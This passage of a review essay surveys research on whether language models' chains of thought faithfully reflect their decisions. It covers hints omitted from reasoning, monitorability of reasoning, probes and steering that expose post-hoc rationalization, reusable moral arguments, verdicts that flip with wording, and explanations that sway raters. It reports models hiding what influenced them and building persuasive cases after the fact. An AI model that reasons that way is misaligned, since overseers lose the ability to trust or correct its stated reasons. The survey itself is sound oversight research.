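where *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. *U* was also higher for information from a tool on every model, and telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed this gap in *U* by at most seven points.

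The absolute figures need caution because some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence. Each issue had two sides, and answers followed the preference only about half the time (43% to 58%, depending on the condition). Where agreement was coincidental, the model had made no decision to follow the preference, so it had none to record. The comparison between user and tool is more reliable because the information was worded identically in both.

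The leading closed models are harder to test this way because outsiders usually see at most a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought can be monitored.

### Is an omitted cause a false reason?

Whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint is partly a matter of judgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found acknowledgment in 74.4%. The second added a panel of three models to judge the chains that the search had missed, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the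 answer and judged that it had in 69.7%.

The classifiers disagreed most about hints that gave somebody's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of these chains as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Claude did. Most of the 883 chains probably mention the opinion without saying that it influenced the answer. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude. A published rate such as DeepSeek-R1's 39% therefore depends on the classifier as well as the model, which makes it risky to compare rates from different studies.

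Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A short text cannot report everything that went into an answer, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. They asked whether the written reasons in chains that fail the hint test had still affected the answer.

One check was to replace the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one it did so in 60%, so those chains had been doing some work. A second check separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question *x* and chain of thought *c*. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint added and *c*ₕ the chain that the model writes when it has seen the hint. Averaged over many questions,

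direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers delete the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote under its influence. If the hinted answer is still more likely than before the hint was added, the hint must have acted partly through the reasoning. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this happened in all three small models they tested and on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

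So the written reasons did help produce the verdict. But, as with Gemini's page counts, they can do that and still omit what prompted them. Every stated reason might be true, and the overseer would still be reading a case for C that the model made only because somebody said C. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted cause is not a false reason. But the omission can do as much harm as a falsehood when an overseer is deciding how much the argument should count, because it hides how the model came to select those reasons.

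They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Among 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This supports the idea that the model can report the influence and often leaves it out for brevity. But if the chance of a mention were the same on every question and every attempt, 13% per attempt would be enough to produce that result, and an overseer usually reads only one attempt. For the small models, extra samples made almost no difference with the two less obvious kinds of hint, which were a tag in the prompt's metadata and a pattern of black squares marking the answers.

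The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated their checks of whether the reasons mattered, using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

A more direct approach is to look for the verdict inside the model before it writes any reasons. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the model's final answer from these activations.

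Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether probes could predict five small models' answers at the last token before the reasoning began. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random case ending in yes above a random case ending in no, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The probes scored above 0.99 for every model on whether a social interaction was acceptable, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They scored lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning generally helped most on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

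A probe can predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. Cox and colleagues also tested this by altering the reasoning. When they replaced it with dots, the answer stayed the same at least 80% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need their reasons. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history. The probes had predicted the original answers on that task almost perfectly, so they had detected a strong leaning that a contrary argument could still overturn.

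The researchers then pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with yes or with no, a technique called *steering*, and read what the model wrote. In one case the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. Steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The first kind of failure is worse for an overseer, who would have to know something about Messi to catch it, whereas the second can be caught by reading the argument alone.

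Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results when models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, probes could read the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often rationalized the new decision in its chain of thought. These experiments show that a model can write reasons to fit a verdict imposed from outside, but they are weaker evidence about what it does without steering. Cox and colleagues, for instance, steered the model at every token of the reasoning, and a model's natural leaning might not act on it that constantly.

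### Easy and hard questions

Much of this evidence comes from small models or easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer at each point in the chain of thought, using three methods. A probe predicted it from the model's activations. For a forced answer, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose. A monitor, which was another model, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

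On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate near the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the written reasoning tracked the model's internal state almost exactly. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, a reduction of only about half.

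They call the early-decided reasoning performative, but the evidence doesn't quite establish the pretence that word suggests. A student who recognizes the right answer at once may still write out the reasons for it, and these may be the same reasons that made it recognizable. But if the student writes as though weighing four options in turn, a reader would be wrong to infer that the choice was close. Some signs of hesitation seem genuine. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in answers where the probe also showed a large shift, though not reliably at the same moment.

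Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models rely on their written steps in hard tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, the written step had mattered. With Gemma 2 9B, this happened in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic problems, where the model's usual accuracy was 86.5%. It happened in 22.3% on MMLU, where accuracy was 74.8%, and in 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where accuracy was 57.9%.

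Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of this to difficulty, but the kind of mistake also seems to matter. On hard multistep arithmetic, changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading assertions did so roughly a fifth of the time. A correct answer does not show that the model ignored its reasoning, since it might have read the mistake and corrected it. Their classifiers could not reliably tell these two cases apart. The share of recoveries classified as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to check its own work, followed planted mistakes much less often.

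Still, across the experiments, written reasons constrain the verdict more when the model cannot easily answer without them. This is the best argument for reading chains of thought, because overseers most need help with hard questions. But the effect depends on how hard the question is for the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, and on the same MMLU questions the largest model's answer was readable earliest. As models improve, more of the questions that are hard for people will be easy for models, and the reasons given for those answers may have little to do with how the model reached them.

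### Where leanings come from, and what they do to reasons

Some of a model's leanings come from features of a question that nobody would offer as a reason. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model that says yes when asked whether it approves of an action should say no when asked whether it opposes it, but models often give the same answer to both questions. The cause might be a bias toward a particular word, toward an option's position, or toward affirming whatever the question proposes.

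Huang separated the first two by also swapping the order in which "yes" and "no" were printed. Let *d* measure the contradiction, from −1 for a model that always says no to both questions to +1 for one that always says yes to both. Then

word effect = ½ (*d* with yes first + *d* with no first)

position effect = ½ (*d* with yes first − *d* with no first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, *d* was −0.91 when yes came first. The model favored the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70) and whichever option came last (a position effect of −0.21). Both effects favored "no" when yes came first, but they opposed each other when no came first, so *d* was then about −0.49.

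To detect a pull towards affirming, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied what they stood for. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had looked almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, at −0.08, but the test with labels showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Reasoning reduced only some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's contradiction 0.70 closer to zero and lowered Luna's pull towards affirming to +0.22, but Luna's score on the yes/no questions hardly changed.

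These pulls made little difference when a model clearly favoured one course of action and a large difference when it was nearly undecided. This is a problem for anyone relying on the model's reasons, because a respectable argument for either side is easiest to write when a dilemma is nearly balanced. Huang measured only the verdicts, not whether the models' explanations mention the wording, though it would be surprising if they did. In the example of the river and the salt flat, Gemini's reasoning never mentioned the order of the two places.

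Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at what happens to the reasons once a leaning exists. They split the process into two stages:

P(*A*, *R* | *Q*) = P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*)

Here *Q* is the question, *R* the written reasoning and *A* the answer. A leaning can affect the first factor, by shaping which reasons the model writes, or the second, by shaping what it concludes from them. The researchers used the probabilities a model gave each option when it had to answer without reasoning as a proxy for the leaning.

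Most of the reported results are for Mistral 7B on common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured one option initially, it wrote shorter chains of thought, said more in favour of the option it ended up supporting and less against the others, and usually kept its original answer. This could be harmless, since a question with an obvious answer needs little argument, but the pattern also held when the model was confidently wrong. In those cases it generally followed its own reasoning faithfully enough, but the reasoning was wrong, so a check on whether the conclusion follows from the reasons would not catch the error. The study covers three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is correlational, so it cannot show that the initial preference caused the one-sided reasons, though the steering experiments make that more plausible.

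Reasons can also change the verdict. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked three mid-sized models to answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were particular American residents. Each model answered matched questions with a choice alone, with a choice followed by a short explanation, and with the explanation first. The researchers counted how often the choice differed from the one the model made without explaining.

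| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column shows how much the choices varied when the explanation came too late to affect them. Qwen's and Gemma's choices varied very little, so writing the explanation first probably did change them. Much of Phi-4's apparent change may be ordinary variation between runs, and its shifts towards and away from supporting the housing nearly cancelled out. Qwen and Gemma became less supportive on average. All three models mentioned distance from the development more often when they explained first, which may have contributed to the drop in support, but the experiment did not test that.

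Explanations given before the verdict can therefore be more closely tied to it than ones given afterwards, and still mislead someone who wants to know why a model usually chooses as it does. If Gemma is going to make its choices without explaining them, an overseer who asks it to reason aloud first will get an explanation of a different choice from the one it would otherwise make about a third of the time.

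## Moral arguments that models reuse across cases and verdicts

Like the housing survey, many of the moral questions that people ask models have no correct answers. An overseer can't check the verdict against a known answer, so they have to judge mainly by the argument. If models use the same few arguments in every case, and can use them to support either verdict, the overseer will learn very little from reading them.

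### Schemes and critical questions

An *argumentation scheme* is a standard pattern of reasoning, such as argument from analogy, from expert opinion or from consequences. Each scheme has a list of *critical questions* about the ways an argument of that kind can fail. Douglas Walton, the philosopher most associated with the idea, held that such an argument creates only a presumption in favour of its conclusion. The presumption lasts until someone asks a critical question that the arguer cannot answer.

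Many moral arguments follow a scheme called value-based practical reasoning. The arguer has a goal, holds a value that supports the goal, and concludes that they ought to take some action because it would achieve the goal. Suppose a nurse sees a friend give a patient the wrong dose. The patient is unharmed, and the friend begs her not to report it. The nurse could use this scheme to argue either for reporting the error or for keeping quiet.

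| Step | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent the next mistake | Prevent the next mistake |
| Value | Patients' safety | Patients' safety |
| Means | A report lets the hospital find out what went wrong | A friend who still trusts her will admit the next mistake in time to fix it |
| Verdict | Report it | Don't report it |

The two arguments differ only in a claim about what would work, and the critical questions test that claim by asking whether the action would achieve the goal, whether there is a better way to achieve it, and whether it would damage something that matters more. The first argument is weak if the hospital sacks everyone who makes a mistake, because a report will then teach the other nurses to hide theirs, while the second is weak if the hospital investigates calmly and improves its procedures. The dilemma doesn't specify how the hospital behaves,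 so a fluent arguer can assume whatever behaviour suits the verdict and then answer every question easily.

### Nine models under questioning

Henselmans and colleagues built a test out of critical questions. They took 200 dilemmas from the ambiguous part of MoralChoice, a published collection, and left out the pair of options that comes with each dilemma, so that the models could answer however they liked. The test has four phases:

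1. The model gives its chain of thought, its verdict and its justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks out the most prominent scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score each answer on Govier's three conditions (acceptable, relevant and sufficient), then score the defence as a whole.

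Phases two to four run separately for the chain of thought and the justification. The study includes nine models, but its results on schemes cover only eight because GPT-5.4's chain of thought was encrypted.

Value-based practical reasoning was the main scheme in about 72% of the chains of thought and 67% of the justifications. These shares are weak evidence that a model uses one argument for everything. A dilemma requires a choice between conflicting values, so most people's answers would probably fit the scheme too. The label is also broad enough to cover both arguments about the nurse, and it would cover an argument about euthanasia or a broken promise.

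Within a single response, the justification often followed a different scheme from the chain of thought, on about 20% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42% for Llama 3.3, with the other models in between. One scheme is so common that the two texts would match about half the time even if they were unrelated (0.72 × 0.67 = 0.48 from that scheme alone). They actually matched 72% of the time on average, so the justifications did follow the reasoning, but loosely. Some of the mismatches may also come from the labelling, since one model did all the classifying and a text that mentions both a value and a consequence could be classified under either.

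The clearest shift was towards arguments from consequences, which rose from about 8% of chains of thought to 16% of justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that these arguments are easier to defend to a reader in a short text because they involve particular people and outcomes. Anyone who read only the justifications would then overestimate how much weight the models gave consequences.

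A defence failed if it got the lowest score on any condition, and 18.2% did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed about half the time and together produced two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time, and the other six models between 3% and 13%. The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the rest.

However, scores differed sharply between the conditions. The answers were almost always relevant and their claims were usually acceptable. Seven of the models averaged between 0.48 and 0.61 on whether the whole defence dealt adequately with the questions, where 0.5 means "partly". Claude and Llama scored lower. The models had respectable but not decisive reasons for their verdicts, which is roughly what one would expect if the dilemmas really are balanced.

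Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words like "might" and "perhaps" 50% more often. Models contradicted or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of defences. More often, they narrowed their claims when questioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt in the first person in 35% of its defences, twice the rate of the other models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude failed Claude's defences at about the same rate. Llama's failures partly reflect trouble with the answer format. The scoring treats a narrowed claim as a weakness, but Henselmans and colleagues point out that it can be a fair response to a good question, and they could not separate fair concessions from evasions. A model that admits its reasons do not settle a balanced dilemma may be more useful to an overseer than one that always answers confidently.

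The models also defended their chains of thought slightly better than their justifications, which is surprising because they wrote the justifications for a reader. This may be partly because they could see both texts when defending a chain of thought, but only the justification when defending a justification.

Henselmans and colleagues did not ask the models to defend the opposite verdict. If a model would have defended staying silent just as well as it defended reporting the friend, the quality of its defense is no evidence that reporting is right.

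### The facsimile problem

The test responds to a worry that Haas and colleagues raised in *Nature* in 2026. According to Henselmans and colleagues, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The *facsimile problem* is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that it reaches a moral answer by anything like the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. The model may only be imitating that reasoning. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that would expose any such imitation.

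Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the hypothesis is wrong for their dilemmas. A superficial imitation should fail when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument, and the models' arguments held up. This counts in the models' favour because it rules out a system that can only recite a prepared argument. But a system could still be good at producing arguments and answering objections even if its arguments had no part in its verdict, just as a barrister can answer hard questions about a case she was assigned. The researchers also note that the models which did well under questioning failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent when they acted as agents, and conclude that being able to defend a verdict does not entail being able to keep one stable.

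### More talk of consequences after the verdict

An earlier paper, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), also found that models argue more from consequences after giving a verdict than before. It used 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. A judge model sorted the stated reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most to contribute in future. The other eight, which were deontological, appealed to duties, rights or rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

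Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total when models reasoned before deciding and 62% when they decided first. The consequentialist share minus the deontological share averaged 0.05 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

When the groups differed in size, the models that decided first also saved the larger one less often, even though they talked more about consequences. They scored 0.64 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Samway and colleagues suspect that models deciding first rely on associations with things like age and status, then construct a consequentialist case for the choice. Such a case would be easy to construct for either choice between five criminals and one doctor, since saving the most lives is a consequentialist reason to save the criminals and the doctor's future contribution is a consequentialist reason to save the doctor.

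The two studies found a shift in the same direction but measured different things. Henselmans and colleagues compared two texts that accompanied the same verdict, so the difference they found is in presentation. Samway and colleagues compared two orders of prompting that led to different verdicts, so some of the reasons may have changed only because the verdicts did. Samway and colleagues also found that five of the six reasoning models they tested gave more consequentialist reasons than the most similar ordinary model, so more reasoning does not always mean less talk of consequences.

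Every model's stated reasons also appealed more to duties when the groups were equal in size and more to consequences when they were unequal. That makes sense, because with equal groups the number of lives saved is the same either way. But citing the equal worth of every life in one case does not commit a model to any particular choice in the next. In the trolley problems, models that often gave this reason also tended to save the larger group, though the same reason could equally support tossing a coin.

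Reasons given before the decision matched the choices better than reasons given afterwards. For example, models that cited the number of lives more often also saved the larger group more often, and this correlation was stronger when the reasons came first. The correlation is across models, so it does not show that the reasons produced any particular choice.

### The same quarrel, judged differently

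van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept the moral conflict fixed and changed how someone described it or asked about it. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways that were meant to preserve the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault.

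| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| Added hints about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

The system prompt is the text that sets up a model before the user's message. The last two figures are less precise than the others because they come from 100 unaltered posts, but both are well above the rate at which the models disagreed with themselves. Explaining first changed between 13% (Claude) and 30% (Qwen) of verdicts. It had also changed choices in the housing survey.

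In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine often gave her debilitating anxiety. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the same three models blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he had overstepped instead of respecting her autonomy. These criticisms are reasonable, but they apply equally to the first version, in which he had done the same thing.

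One could defend the models here, since a man who sees nothing wrong with his behaviour may deserve more blame than one who is unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that added hints of this kind can count as evidence. They concede that a new point of view may subtly change who seems responsible, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts thought that all of them preserved the central conflict. A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the position of the instructions differs.

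Across the rewritten posts, 58% of the changed verdicts switched whether the narrator was blamed. Retelling the story in the third person changed the most verdicts (27.3%) and made the explanations sound slightly more certain.

In a further experiment, the researchers read the chains of thought of three reasoning models and noted where a model visibly re-checked its conclusion. Verdicts agreed across the three versions of the prompt 37.9% of the time on posts where models re-checked under every version, compared with 76.2% on posts where they never did. When one model re-checked itself on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. This suggests that difficult posts lead to both re-checking and disagreement, and that re-checking probably does not cause the disagreement. An overseer can still treat visible re-checking as a warning that both the verdict and the argument for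 it could easily have gone the other way.

In a more pointed version of the experiment, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took quarrels from the same forum and described each one first from one party's side and then from the other's. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models affirmed both conflicting perspectives in nearly half the cases. In those cases, each party could come away with a reasoned explanation of why they were right.

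Models may be especially lenient when they are not asked for a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models an unaltered post with no instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of the drop came from responses that offered advice and blamed nobody, but this test resembles ordinary use, since most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot do not include instructions for assigning fault.

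### Arguments that sound alike

Models' moral arguments resemble one another in tone. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had a judge model sort more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through keeping to society's rules (stage 4) to abstract principles of justice and rights (stages 5 and 6). The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of responses from people, about half of which fall in stage 4. The models' average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas.

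Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning, probably in training, without the development that normally underlies it. They also describe the responses to different dilemmas as "logically indistinguishable", which goes well beyond their evidence. They compared stage scores, and a stage is a very coarse label. In one dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he cannot afford for his dying wife. He might steal it because a life matters more than property, or refuse because a just system of rights protects everyone only if nobody makes an exception for himself. Both are arguments from abstract principle, but they have different premises and opposite conclusions, and neither has much in common with a principled argument about keeping a promise.

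Kohlberg meant his stages to describe how people reason, not what they choose, so a reader can infer little about an argument's verdict from its stage, whether a person or a model wrote it. A model could score at stage 6 on every dilemma and still write a separate, careful argument for each.

Kasat and colleagues also checked whether the models' reasons fitted their choices. In some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, the argument belonged to stage 5 or 6 but the choice seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. They regard this as a logical inconsistency. But if people can defend either choice with reasoning from any stage, it is unclear what it means for a choice to belong to a stage.

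Overall, reasons and choices were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). This counts against the idea that the models attach lofty reasons to their choices at random. But it does not show that the reasons led to the choices, because post-hoc rationalization would also produce a strong association.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested whether three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters represent moral reasoning style separately from verdict. Half of the questions appealed to a rule ("Given the social rule that ...") and half to outcomes. One direction in the models' activations tracked this difference, and another tracked whether the benchmark called the action acceptable. The two directions were almost uncorrelated. If models represent the style of an argument separately from its verdict, they might combine any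 style with any verdict.

The experiment does not establish that much. "Style" here means how the researcher worded the question, not how the model argued, and Shi found no link between the first direction and the style a model adopted by itself (a correlation of −0.056). On a small set of freshly worded questions, a simple keyword search identified the style more accurately than the probe did (75% against 59%). Steering one model along the direction for style also changed its judgments, so the separation has limits in practice.

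### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can also reach the same verdict as people but give a different reason for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. For three of the five types of case, both also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

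In one case, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll, but every model classified it as morally wrong. The difference would matter if the driver had instead said that his car was new, because that excuse would still be irrelevant but not morally wrong.

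The leading models gave "morally wrong" as the main reason in 57% of their answers about excuses, whereas people most often chose "irrelevant". Several models even applied the label to someone who said a dog didn't need walking soon because he had walked it yesterday. Models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. The repeated use of "morally wrong" is better evidence that models reuse a reason across cases than a shared Kohlberg stage is, because the label is more specific and sometimes doesn't fit.

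People did not agree much about reasons either. In everyday moral cases, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of reasons by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.350 between a person and a model and 0.420 between two people. It was much higher among the leading models, at 0.687. An action can be wrong for several reasons, so a model that gives different reasons from a person is not necessarily mistaken. But even when a model's verdicts match human ones, an overseer cannot assume that its reasons do. Three models that give the same reason may also provide less independent support than three people would.

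### How often people keep the reason and change the verdict

None of these studies of models counts how often a model gives the same argument for opposite verdicts. Cheng and colleagues come closest, because they tested directly whether a model would side with both parties to the same quarrel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested directly whether verdicts change when the conflict stays the same. Neither result shows that the arguments on the two sides matched. The evidence about schemes, trolley problems, Kohlberg stages, internal directions and choices of reason is less direct. It suggests that models' reasons are general enough to support either side, but none of those studies checked whether a model's argument for one verdict also appeared under the other.

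Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, made such a count for people, though not on moral questions. They asked 21 people whether a statement was true, false or undecided given a caption, and later asked the same people about the same statement given the photograph the caption described. Participants briefly explained each answer. The researchers then compared 850 pairs of explanations for statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph.

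| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 234 | 157 |
| Different answer | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too vague to classify. When people changed their answer, they nearly always changed their reason too. When they kept the same reason, their answer changed in 14 of 248 pairs, or about 6%. In one of the 14, the statement placed a scene in Colorado. The person first called the statement undecided because the people in the scene "could be in Colorado", and later called it false because there was no evidence that they were. It seems more likely that the person was unsure what the answers meant than that the argument works for both sides.

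A comparable figure for models would have to account for a difference in the task. The photograph gave people new evidence to cite when they changed their minds. Someone who reversed a moral verdict on unchanged facts would have fewer new reasons to give, and might reuse the old one more than 6% of the time.

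## How explanations sway human raters and model judges

An explanation can change how people rate a model's answer, whether or not the answer is right. One question from a test of common sense asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and raters judge how plausible "bedroom" is as an answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is a private space, and against it by saying that many people share theirs. Neither argument adds facts about the person in the question, but either could sway a rater who read only that one.

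### Better discrimination or easier acceptance

An explanation can improve a rater's *discrimination*, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It can also make the rater more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, measures the two effects separately:

*d′* = z(*W*) − z(*R*)

*c* = ½ [z(*W*) + z(*R*)]

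*W* is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects, and *R* is the share of right answers that the rater rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that the rater accepts answers more readily. Here is an invented rater who sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

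| Effect of the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Easier acceptance | 74% | 56% | 59% | 0.5 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the rater's accuracy has barely changed, but the rater approves far more wrong answers. Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 (60/40) to 1.3 (74/56), whereas better discrimination would raise it to 2.3 (70/30).

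Accepting answers more readily can still make a rater correct more often if the model is usually right. If nine in ten answers were right, the rater in the last row would be correct 71% of the time and the more discriminating rater 70%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the same pattern in a mathematical model of people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice. Accepting more advice helps when the system is much more accurate than they are, and rejecting more helps when it is less accurate. But an overseer is usually there to catch wrong answers, and the rater in the last row would still accept 56% of them, compared with 30% for the more discriminating rater.

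### Arguments about common sense

The question about the radio comes from Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer. People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for, the argument against, or both, which produced 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. These are the averages for the 50 questions about social situations:

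| Argument shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. The gap also fell on the other 50 questions, which were about general knowledge, from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. These raters hardly needed help, since the questions only required common sense, and the arguments seem to have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

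Oddly, right answers received lower ratings when they came with arguments in their favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that something obvious is plausible makes readers doubt that it is obvious. The drop may also be partly due to the baseline, which came from an earlier study, and the overall change for arguments in favour on the social questions fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). The difference between arguments for and against is more reliable because both sets of ratings come from the same experiment.

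Seventeen language models rated the same answers and reacted much as the human raters did, except that arguments in favour also raised their ratings of right answers. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers still narrowed, because the ratings of wrong answers rose more. Among OpenAI's models, for example, an argument in favour added about a quarter of a point to the rating of a right answer and nearly a full point to that of a wrong one.

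### Answers that raters cannot check

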